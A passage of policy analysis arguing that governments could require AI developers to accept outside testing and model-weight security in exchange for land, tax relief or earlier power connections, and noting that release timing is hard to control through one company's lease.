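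Both arguments can be right, because they concern different conditions. On these estimates, a government could get outside testing in exchange for almost any support that a rival site doesn't match. It could get strong security for model weights in exchange for a power connection two months earlier than the developer could find elsewhere, provided the developer itself signs. Both are worthwhile duties, and no developer has yet had to accept them in exchange for American land, tax relief or power.

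The timing of releases is harder to control through a lease with one company, because the lease can't ensure that its rivals will wait too. A developer loses less business from a one-month delay if its rivals must also wait, because customers can't switch to a newer model in the meantime. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and that the whole industry has to act together.
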